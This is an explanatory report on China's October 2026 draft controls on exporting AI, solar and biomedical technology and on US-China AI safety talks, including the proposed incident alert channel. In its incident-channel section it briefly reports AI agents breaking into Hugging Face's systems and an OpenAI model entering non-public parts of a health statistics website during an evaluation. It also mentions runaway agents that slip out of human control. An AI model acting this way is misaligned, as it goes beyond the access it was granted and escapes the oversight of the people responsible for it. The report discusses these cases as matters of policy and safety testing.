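# China's October 2026 Draft AI Export Controls and US-China Rivalry and Dialogue

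## What did China propose on 16 October 2026?

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would put 40 technologies under export control. Twenty-three are in artificial intelligence (AI), including the core technology of the country's largest AI models. The other 17 are in solar power and biomedicine. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited comments on the draft until 15 November. It also required, effective immediately, that certain transfers of the listed technologies be registered before they leave the country.

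The draft came during a long contest with the United States over advanced technology. Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that US-led restrictions have for years kept the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. At the same time, the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a way to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. A trade truce from autumn 2025 was still in place, though commentators called it fragile.

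China's draft controls would restrict much less than the phrase "AI exports" suggests. What AI technology China and the US withhold from each other partly determines whether they can still cooperate on its dangers.

### Weights, compute and access

An export control bans sending a listed item abroad or requires government permission to do so. Familiar controls apply to goods such as weapons, chips and machine tools, but controls can also apply to know-how, such as designs, manufacturing processes and software. A company exports know-how when it sells a patent to a foreign buyer, licenses a process to a foreign factory or sends a file abroad, all of which it can do without going through customs.

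An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers as the model processes huge amounts of text, images or code, until its outputs become useful. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines, or alter it, without asking the company that trained it. Engineers use the number of parameters as a rough measure of a model's size. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

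Training compute, a different measure, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The Chinese draft uses a figure of 10^26 FLOP. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to do that many.

A model's size is only loosely related to its training compute. Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training material. By that estimate, a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses all of them on every token reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens. But many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so they can have a huge number of parameters and still fall well short of 10^26 FLOP. A smaller model can exceed that figure if its training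 run is very long.

Much of the Chinese draft depends on the difference between the two main ways companies let outsiders use their models. Some companies publish a model's weights, which makes it open-weight. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and use it as they like, including for cyberattacks. Other companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The provider can then watch how customers use the model, refuse a request or close an account.

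### The catalogue and its two lists

The draft would amend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China's commerce and science ministries first issued in 2001. They revised it in 2008, 2020 and 2023, and a further revision came out in July 2025 (商务部, 2025). Exporters cannot export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. They can export unlisted technologies freely but must still register the contract.

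CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has translated the catalogue, counts it as one of China's three main lists of controlled exports. The other two cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The ministries' July 2025 notice amending the catalogue, 商务部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), states that any technology with a dual use falls under the separate export-control regime. A company that has cleared one list may therefore still have to check the others.

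The legal authority comes from the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on importing and exporting technology. Article 20 of the law requires the trade ministry to draw up and adjust the catalogue with other departments. The grounds for restricting a technology are broad and, in CSET's translation, include human health and safety, the environment, China's treaty obligations and whatever else other laws and regulations require. Rules outside the catalogue govern how officials decide on licence applications.

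Each entry has a seven-character code, which commentary on the draft uses. The first two digits give the year, the next two the industry and the next two a sequence number. The final letter marks the entry as prohibited (J) or restricted (X). The draft's entry on AI agents, 266505X, is therefore a restricted entry from 2026, the fifth in its sequence in industry 65.

The ministry calls the new revision routine. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the state broadcaster's text of a question-and-answer session, the ministry's spokesperson says that the ministries have adjusted the catalogue many times since 2001, adding and removing entries, and that the revision is not aimed at any particular country. The revision does follow the usual procedure, but the size and direction of the change are unusual.

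In 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, removing 34 and adding four, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), a note by the law firm Han Kun. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the ministries added one entry, on materials for batteries, removed three and modified one. If nothing else has changed since, the catalogue has 132 entries, and forty additions would lengthen it by about 30 percent. The announcement mentions no removals.

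The new draft would tighten controls in three fields: AI, solar power and biomedicine. Han Kun's lawyers had singled out companies in these same fields as winners from the 2023 cuts, which they said made it easier for those companies to do business abroad.

### Forty additions

The ministries propose to prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

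The solar entries cover the making of polysilicon (the purified raw material), wafers and cells. The restricted entries include the engineering of polysilicon plants whose individual lines can produce at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The technology for producing modules from perovskite and tandem cells, two newer designs, would go on the prohibited list. Solar is also the only field in which the draft covers hardware, specifically key equipment that embodies a listed technology. The ministries reason that companies usually transfer solar know-how along with a production line, as engineers install, start and later upgrade it. Companies doing that work abroad would need a technology export licence.

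The biomedical entries concern disease-causing microorganisms, cell and gene therapy, and small nucleic acid drugs. The draft would prohibit the export of Chinese-owned technology platforms for cell and gene therapy, but the ministry told reporters that the rule would not cover licensing such a platform to a foreign partner or using it to do contract research and manufacturing for one. The prohibition would therefore apply mostly to outright transfers of a platform, so counting the prohibited items alone would overstate how much the draft restricts.

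### The AI entries

The announcement groups the 23 AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, sets out the numerical conditions and groups the technologies slightly differently, under large models, agents, chips and clusters. In the article's grouping, models and agents appear under both the prohibited and restricted categories, while chips and clusters appear only under the restricted one.

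Two of the model entries depend on training data. The draft would prohibit exporting large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and would restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Both terms come from Chinese data law. The Data Security Law of 2021 grades data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. Core data, which bears on national security and the lifelines of the economy, has the strictest protection, and important data is the next grade down. Neither entry depends on how capable a model is, so a modest model trained on power grid records could be barred from export while a far stronger one trained only on public web pages is not.

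For models in general the draft has three tests, and a model that meets any one of them is restricted:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability puts it among the top ten in the world.

Since meeting any one test is enough, a developer cannot avoid the controls by keeping the parameter count low if the training run was very large, or by limiting compute if the model has too many parameters. Compute and parameter count are fixed when training ends, but a place in the top ten, the third test, depends on other developers' models. A model could drop off the restricted side because foreign competitors released better ones, and two rankings that use different benchmarks may disagree about which model is tenth. The spokesperson promised that the ministries would keep adjusting the catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced.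 That could matter for the fixed thresholds, since large models keep getting larger. Some already exceed the parameter threshold. Chan names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than 2 trillion parameters, though the draft names no models.

AI agents are systems that use a model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, often by operating other software. The draft would restrict an agent technology that meets any one of these conditions, as 荣 lists them:

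| Ability | Threshold for restriction |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks |
| Working in groups | Runs at least 60 cooperating agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency |
| Using tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

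A further set of conditions covers an agent only if it meets all of them. The numerical thresholds are less firm than a parameter count because an agent's success rate depends heavily on the tasks the tester chooses. The same product might score 95 percent on office errands and 60 percent on software repair. To determine whether an agent exceeds the thresholds, an exporter will need to know which test the ministry accepts.

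The draft would also prohibit the export of any agent that reaches the performance level of restricted entry 266505X and is used wholly or mainly in critical information infrastructure, defence, core government work or similarly sensitive settings. *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the same two conditions. The prohibition would not cover a defence ministry's agent that falls below the performance level. It also would not cover an agent that reaches that level but is used to book travel, though exporting that agent would still require a licence.

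Two entries concern computer security. The ministries would prohibit technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, citing the danger to critical infrastructure, defence and government systems if hostile groups obtained it. They would restrict but not prohibit technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. The spokesperson gave no reason for treating the two differently. One plausible reason is that defenders also look for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, so these tools have legitimate uses that self-varying malicious code mostly lacks.

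The remaining AI entries cover computing clusters and chip design. Computing clusters are large groups of chips wired together to work as one machine, which companies use to train big models. The chip design entries include some AI processors and memory chips, according to Chan, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) specifies designs for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips. In a 2.5-dimensional design, several chips sit side by side on a shared base that connects them, and in a 3-dimensional one they are stacked. Both methods increase a package's performance without making each transistor smaller.

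These hardware entries concern know-how. The spokesperson said the rule does not cover products made with the listed technologies, so a finished chip is not a controlled export just because its design method is on the list. Solar equipment is the exception described above.

### Where the line falls

A Chinese company can take a model abroad in many ways, and the ministry judges each by whether a restricted technology moves out of China. Running a restricted model on servers abroad does move it, because the weights have to be on those servers, but answering a foreign customer's questions from a server in China does not. The announcement and the ministry's answers to reporters give the following scheme for AI.

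| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Passes on technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases a listed AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar easing |
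| Exports technology for an overseas computing centre that it builds and runs itself | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Deploys a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Deploys a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Exports a prohibited technology | Forbidden |

Exporters would still have to file for an automatic licence, but the ministry described the arrangement as more or less "export upon reporting", so approval should be quick and refusal rare. The same easing would apply when a Chinese firm has its chips manufactured at a foreign plant, does joint research with foreign resources or takes part in writing international standards. Members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025, would get additional help with exports for training, technology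 sharing and common rules.

The draft's treatment of overseas servers shows that the ministries care about who controls a restricted model's weights, as well as whether the weights leave China. For example, a Chinese developer that runs such a model in its own data centre in Singapore could qualify for an automatic licence, on the ground that the risk there is relatively controllable, while running the same model in a foreign customer's data centre there would require an ordinary licence.

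The draft rule makes two concessions for open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, and it provides an automatic licence for making a listed technology public. A company planning to publish the weights of a model above one of the thresholds therefore holds a restricted technology until release and needs a licence to release it. This gives the ministry a checkpoint before release, the only time it could control the weights, since anyone can download them afterwards. The ministry's stated policy is to encourage open release and allow such exports, but observers disagree about whether officials would ever use the checkpoint to stop one.

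Foreigners who use Chinese AI through an app or an API should notice no difference. The rules would most affect companies that want to sell or license an unpublished model for installation on a foreign customer's machines, or to sell themselves to a foreign owner. The spokesperson said the vast majority of AI technologies could still be exported freely. That is probably true by number of technologies, but it is less reassuring about the strongest models, because those are the ones that meet the top-ten test.

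### The registration duty already in force

The interim registration took effect on 16 October, but none of the prohibitions or licence requirements described so far did. Press coverage did not always make this clear. Fortune ran the same Associated Press report under the headline *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), in which "implements" was wrong. The interim registration lasts until the ministries formally revise the catalogue and the revision comes into force.

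Under the announcement from 商务部, anyone exporting a technology in the draft's annex must first register on the ministry's online platform in any of these cases:

- they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- they license technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner of the technology, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party;
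- the ministry has expressly required registration, by a notice or similar means.

The third case covers transactions even if no files are transferred. If a foreign company buys a Chinese AI developer, the deal has to be registered because the technology now has a foreign owner, even if the engineers and servers stay in Hangzhou. The fourth case lets the ministry add other cases without amending the announcement.

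Exporters use the form to report the exporter and recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its purpose, and how much money they expect to receive. A company sending several technologies to one recipient at the same time may list them on a single form. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October must also be registered, such as a licensing deal signed in September that was still under way. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which the agent thresholds will make difficult. The rule is stricter for solar equipment, where every export of the key equipment in the annex requires registration.

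Registration is less demanding than licensing, because the announcement requires companies to report exports but sets out no procedure for approving them. The ministry said it wanted to learn what demand there is for these exports, improve its management of them and guard against potential risks. It cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as its authority. Under the announcement's wording, a company could register and then export a technology that the ministries intend to prohibit, as long as no other law prevented it. Few companies are likely to try this, because registering would tell the ministry what they plan to do, with whom and for how much, a few weeks or months before the ministry may gain the power to forbid it.

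On 22 October, six days after the announcement, two AI developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, were said to have completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) attributes this to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The article also calls the result an "approval", which goes beyond what the announcement provides for, though developers may find registration and approval hard to tell apart in practice. The registrations also suggest that the interim duty applies to open releases. The announcement's four cases don't mention open releases, but publishing weights under an open licence permits people abroad to use the technology, and the two companies evidently registered on a similar reading.

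On 29 October, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) described the draft as still a proposal. The comment period ended on 15 November. Any action the ministries have taken on the draft since then is unconfirmed.

In the previous full revision, the ministries published a draft for comment at the end of 2022 and the final catalogue on 21 December 2023, which took effect the same day. 段 and colleagues found that between the two versions, the ministries deleted more entries and, after hearing from industry, narrowed or clarified some of the new ones on frontier technologies. The ministries may move faster this time, and they say they consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. But given the 2023 precedent, the 10^26 FLOP, the 2 trillion parameters and the top-ten test may still change, and the ministries specifically asked for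 comments on the indicators.

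## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI safety?

Three weeks before China published the draft, it agreed with the United States to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents. The two governments announced this at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. In November, a US official described a further understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of this limits the AI systems that companies or armed forces may build.

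The September agreement revived an effort that began under President Joe Biden and then lapsed.

### The first attempt, 2023 to 2024

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that advanced AI carried risks and that their officials should discuss them in bilateral talks. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, though press reports beforehand had raised the possibility. Two weeks earlier, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risks by 28 countries and the European Union at a summit in Britain.

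US and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after taking six months to arrange it. The US delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which included people from the science and industry ministries. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. According to their separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, which US officials had said in advance they would not negotiate. Both sides also explained how their governments approach AI safety, and both called the exchange constructive.

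The most concrete result of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, when he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made that commitment in 2022, but China had not.

The Lima statement covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the earlier steps, such as the analysis of radar and satellite data, where an AI error could convince a leader that an attack had begun. Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance, and neither was known to want a machine to make the launch decision, so the commitment required little of either. Still, both published it in almost the same words, and it concerns nuclear war, about the worst thing a faulty AI system could set off.

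### Lapse and revival

The Geneva delegations did not hold a second round under Biden, and the talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The two governments' approaches to managing AI internationally also diverged. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan for winning the AI race, which called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later China proposed a body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, they dealt mainly with tariffs and export controls.

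Trump and Xi returned to AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, where the two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The leaders signed nothing on the subject, and an article by Stan (2026) was headlined *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Both accounts can be true, because the governments had agreed only to hold talks. The first talks on record came four months later.

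Meanwhile, some former US officials argued that the talks were in the national interest because Washington would gain valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, Chow reported. Beijing could expect to learn similar things about the United States, but that need not count against the talks. If each government overestimates how close the other is to a dangerous capability, both have a reason to hurry. Better information might slow them down, or it might confirm their fears. The outcome depends on what the officials tell each other, and the public record so far contains almost nothing on that.

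### New York, 20 September 2026

The new round began as part of a trade negotiation. On Sunday 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, four days before their presidents were due to meet in Washington. After a paragraph on economic matters, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says only that the teams also discussed it.

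The American side was more forthcoming. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that the officials had discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Sing Tao Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) that the risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common view include runaway agents, meaning AI agents that keep acting after people have lost control of them. The newspaper also reported Bessent's statement that senior officials would meet again on AI in Shenzhen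 in November.

On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two governments had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva, so the New York meeting was the first only under that mechanism.

Diplomats and national security officials ran the Geneva meeting, while in New York trade negotiators discussed AI as one item on their agenda. One advantage is that Bessent and He meet often and report to their presidents, so they are unlikely to drop the subject for two years, as their predecessors did. But trade negotiators do not usually know much about testing AI models, and the AI talks could stop if the trade talks broke down. The arrangement may not last, since on 26 September the Chinese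 foreign ministry listed AI separately from trade among the results of the summit.

### One agreement, two texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that both countries are major AI powers and that they compete but have even more room to cooperate. He said they should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and proposed that they continue the AI dialogue, prevent misuse together and keep the technology under human control. Trump replied, according to the same readout, that AI affects the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it and cooperate more.

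Trump was less enthusiastic in public. The full headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership in AI. Both leaders, however, had rejected calls from within the US technology industry to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera report.

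The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI in full, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the same terms. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of eight points, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh.

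| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | Already "established" | The sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
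| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention |

In both texts, the two governments set up the same talks for the same purpose and promise the same channel. This suggests that officials worked from a shared draft and that each side then adjusted the wording for its domestic audience.

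The two texts differ only slightly on the date. The American wording would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording points to one particular month. Both governments expected to be in Shenzhen in November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, so they probably had the same occasion in mind. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange rather than the first, so the two governments evidently counted the New York meeting as part of the AI Dialogue, even though they announced the Dialogue only afterwards.

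### Why the White House writes "super intelligence"

The American name comes from Trump, who told the United Nations General Assembly that same week that the US government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all its documents. According to The Korea Times, his reason is that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

The White House uses "superintelligence", or "SI", for the whole technology, including the chatbots and agents that people already use. In AI research, where the word is older, it usually means a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost everything, and no such system is publicly known to exist. The SI Dialogue is therefore not limited to the dangers of some future system, and an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary commercial model. The Chinese text is less ambiguous on this point.

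The White House reported that both sides had accepted the new name, but Trump wrote after the state dinner only that Xi "seemed to like" it. Chinese officials have continued to use the old one. The foreign ministry's text uses "AI" throughout, and Xinhua's Chinese-language version, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses the standard term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能. The disagreement over the name is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it shows that one government's fact sheet doesn't prove what the other has accepted.

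### What the texts leave out

In both texts, the governments agree mainly to "exchange views". Neither government promised to limit the training of any model, to test models before release or to let the other inspect anything. The texts do not name the officials who will attend, how often they will meet or what they will discuss beyond "risks and benefits". They set no deadline for opening the incident channel. Berkowitz pointed out that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Neither AI passage mentions export controls.

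Other parts of the same documents show that the negotiators could be specific when they had settled something. The White House fact sheet gives a dollar figure for tariff relief and the tonnage of coal that China plans to import in 2027 and again in 2028. The only number in the AI passage is the date of the next meeting.

The vagueness may be deliberate, since the two governments want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed dialogue but wrote in a post quoted by Stan that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. When asked on 28 September whether the bilateral talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China regards the UN as the main channel for that.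 Guo also confirmed that China wants to continue the talks, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Washington wants to keep the talks from turning into international rules, while Beijing wants such rules and would rather write them at the UN. A dialogue that only exchanges views suits both. Agreeing on something like a common standard for testing models would be harder, because officials would first have to decide whether it applied to anyone else.

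### Bessent's agenda for November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the talks should cover. He was to travel to China the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised the speech, and ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries a longer version of that report.

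Bessent told the audience that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. They would go on competing. The purpose of the dialogue was to guard against risks that they share and to prevent misunderstandings between them. He then named three subjects:

- the best ways to evaluate and test advanced models before companies release them;
- how to keep human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology;
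- a direct channel through which each side could alert the other to serious incidents.

The September texts include the channel but not testing. Bessent raised testing with the words "we also expect", so it was an American expectation about the agenda, not something China had publicly agreed to. Chinese coverage did not contradict him. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the website of the broadcaster Phoenix, reported that the United States hoped to exchange testing standards with China and that the two would build the channel together. At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for making cooperation the main line of the relationship and managing differences carefully. He named science and technology among the fields in which China wanted to cooperate more.

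Testing is a sensible subject for two rivals to start with because officials can compare methods without handing over any model or its weights. Before releasing a model, a developer can check, for example, whether it helps a novice break into a computer network or whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop. If both countries used similar tests, each could more easily interpret the other's warnings about dangerous results.

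But even methods can be sensitive. A good test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has to include realistic attacks, and a description of how testers got a model to misbehave also tells others how to do it. The officials would have to decide how much detail to share, and the more useful the exchange was for safety, the more it would reveal. Both governments also endorse keeping humans in command, a principle that raises fewer secrecy problems but is harder to define. Bessent did not say which decisions people must make themselves and which they may leave to a machine.

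### Did the November exchange take place?

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming on 17 November, the day before the APEC leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. No known public record confirms that officials also held a separate session of the AI Dialogue, and no list of participants or statement of results is known.

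The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports that Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to address AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI always stays under human control. The account mentions neither the AI Dialogue nor the incident channel. It reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their overall relationship but does not specify whether the plan will cover AI.

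The leaders' conversation may itself have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times had taken "the next exchange" in the September fact sheet to mean the expected meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, both governments kept their word, but in a disappointing way. Bessent had promised nine days earlier that the two countries would compare methods for testing models, which two presidents with Taiwan, trade and drug trafficking to discuss cannot do.

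The main news about AI came from Bessent after he returned to the United States. In a television interview on 20 November, he listed an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI as one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes two versions of the agreement. The first requires human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", while the second says neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

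The second version is much narrower. A drone's choice of target is a military decision, so the first version would require a person to take part in it. Under the second, a commander could order the operation and leave the choice of targets to the drones. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in Lima when discussing nuclear weapons. A person who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

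The Lima statement appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, but the military understanding rests on Bessent's interview. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control. That remark is compatible with what Bessent described, and he is unlikely to have invented the understanding, but the remark does not commit the Chinese military to anything. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

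BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an item on a news aggregator, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview supports such a general agreement. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the understanding on military AI.

Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that major disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained despite the friendly tone of the meeting. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. In the same interview, Bessent argued that staying ahead was US companies' best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military promise to keep humans involved had nothing to do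 with competition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

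## How would a US-China channel for AI incidents work?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published no design for it, and there is no public sign that it is operating. Bessent proposed the channel for the United States in New York in September 2026. He then called it a "notification mechanism", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented it as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty, and that Beijing had not yet responded. Beijing agreed at the Washington summit later that week.

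Public evidence since then suggests that the channel is still only a plan, though officials may have set it up privately. On 18 November, Al-Sayed (2026) still wrote in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that Trump and Xi might discuss establishing the channel that week. After they met, Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but added that "we didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported. Bessent did not mention the channel in the remarks that AsiaOne carried the next day.

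Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes noted that the two governments had not specified which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents based on OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a US-based company that hosts open-weight models, including many Chinese ones. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the intruders as an autonomous swarm of 700 agents but does not explain who started them or why. Accounts of the incident differ, so the figure of 700 is less certain than the intrusion.

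OpenAI has disclosed another case, according to EconoTimes. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

China was not the target in either case, but an American company's model had entered a foreign government's system without any known order from Washington. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether the intrusion was an accident or American espionage.

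### What would count as an incident?

In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, which defines them by their potential harm. His November description also depended on whose model was involved. He expected that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of his speech.

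Open-weight models make the test of origin hard to apply. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital. The developer cannot see how they use it, and Chinese officials may learn of the attack from the news. American officials might still expect China to warn them, since Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. The problem is smaller when users reach a model through an API, because the provider can monitor them.

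The test of harm has a different weakness, because the two governments may disagree about what is harmful enough to report. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that they lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notification. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Their task was easier because a nuclear explosion needs little definition, while an AI incident may look like an ordinary computer fault or break-in for days.

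The July incident meets the test of origin, because the agents ran on American models, but US officials could have argued either way on the test of harm. The known victim was also an American company, and a hosting site is not a military network. Chinese officials would still have had good reasons to want an alert. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and would want to know whether the intruders had altered any files. The agents' behaviour also matters apart from the damage, because if hundreds of agents can act together without anyone directing them, the next group may end up somewhere more dangerous.

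The US and China could agree on a short list of cases that always qualify, such as an agent that its developer cannot stop or an AI system that enters a nuclear command network, and leave the rest to judgement. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides would need a protocol for classifying incidents, designated contacts, and emergency procedures.

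### Who would decide that it is serious?

In most cases, company employees would be the first to know about an AI incident. In July, they were probably engineers at OpenAI or Hugging Face. Before the US could warn Beijing, the company would have had to tell a government agency, the agency would have had to judge the incident serious, and someone with enough authority would have had to approve a message to a rival power. At each stage, someone can decide to wait for more information.

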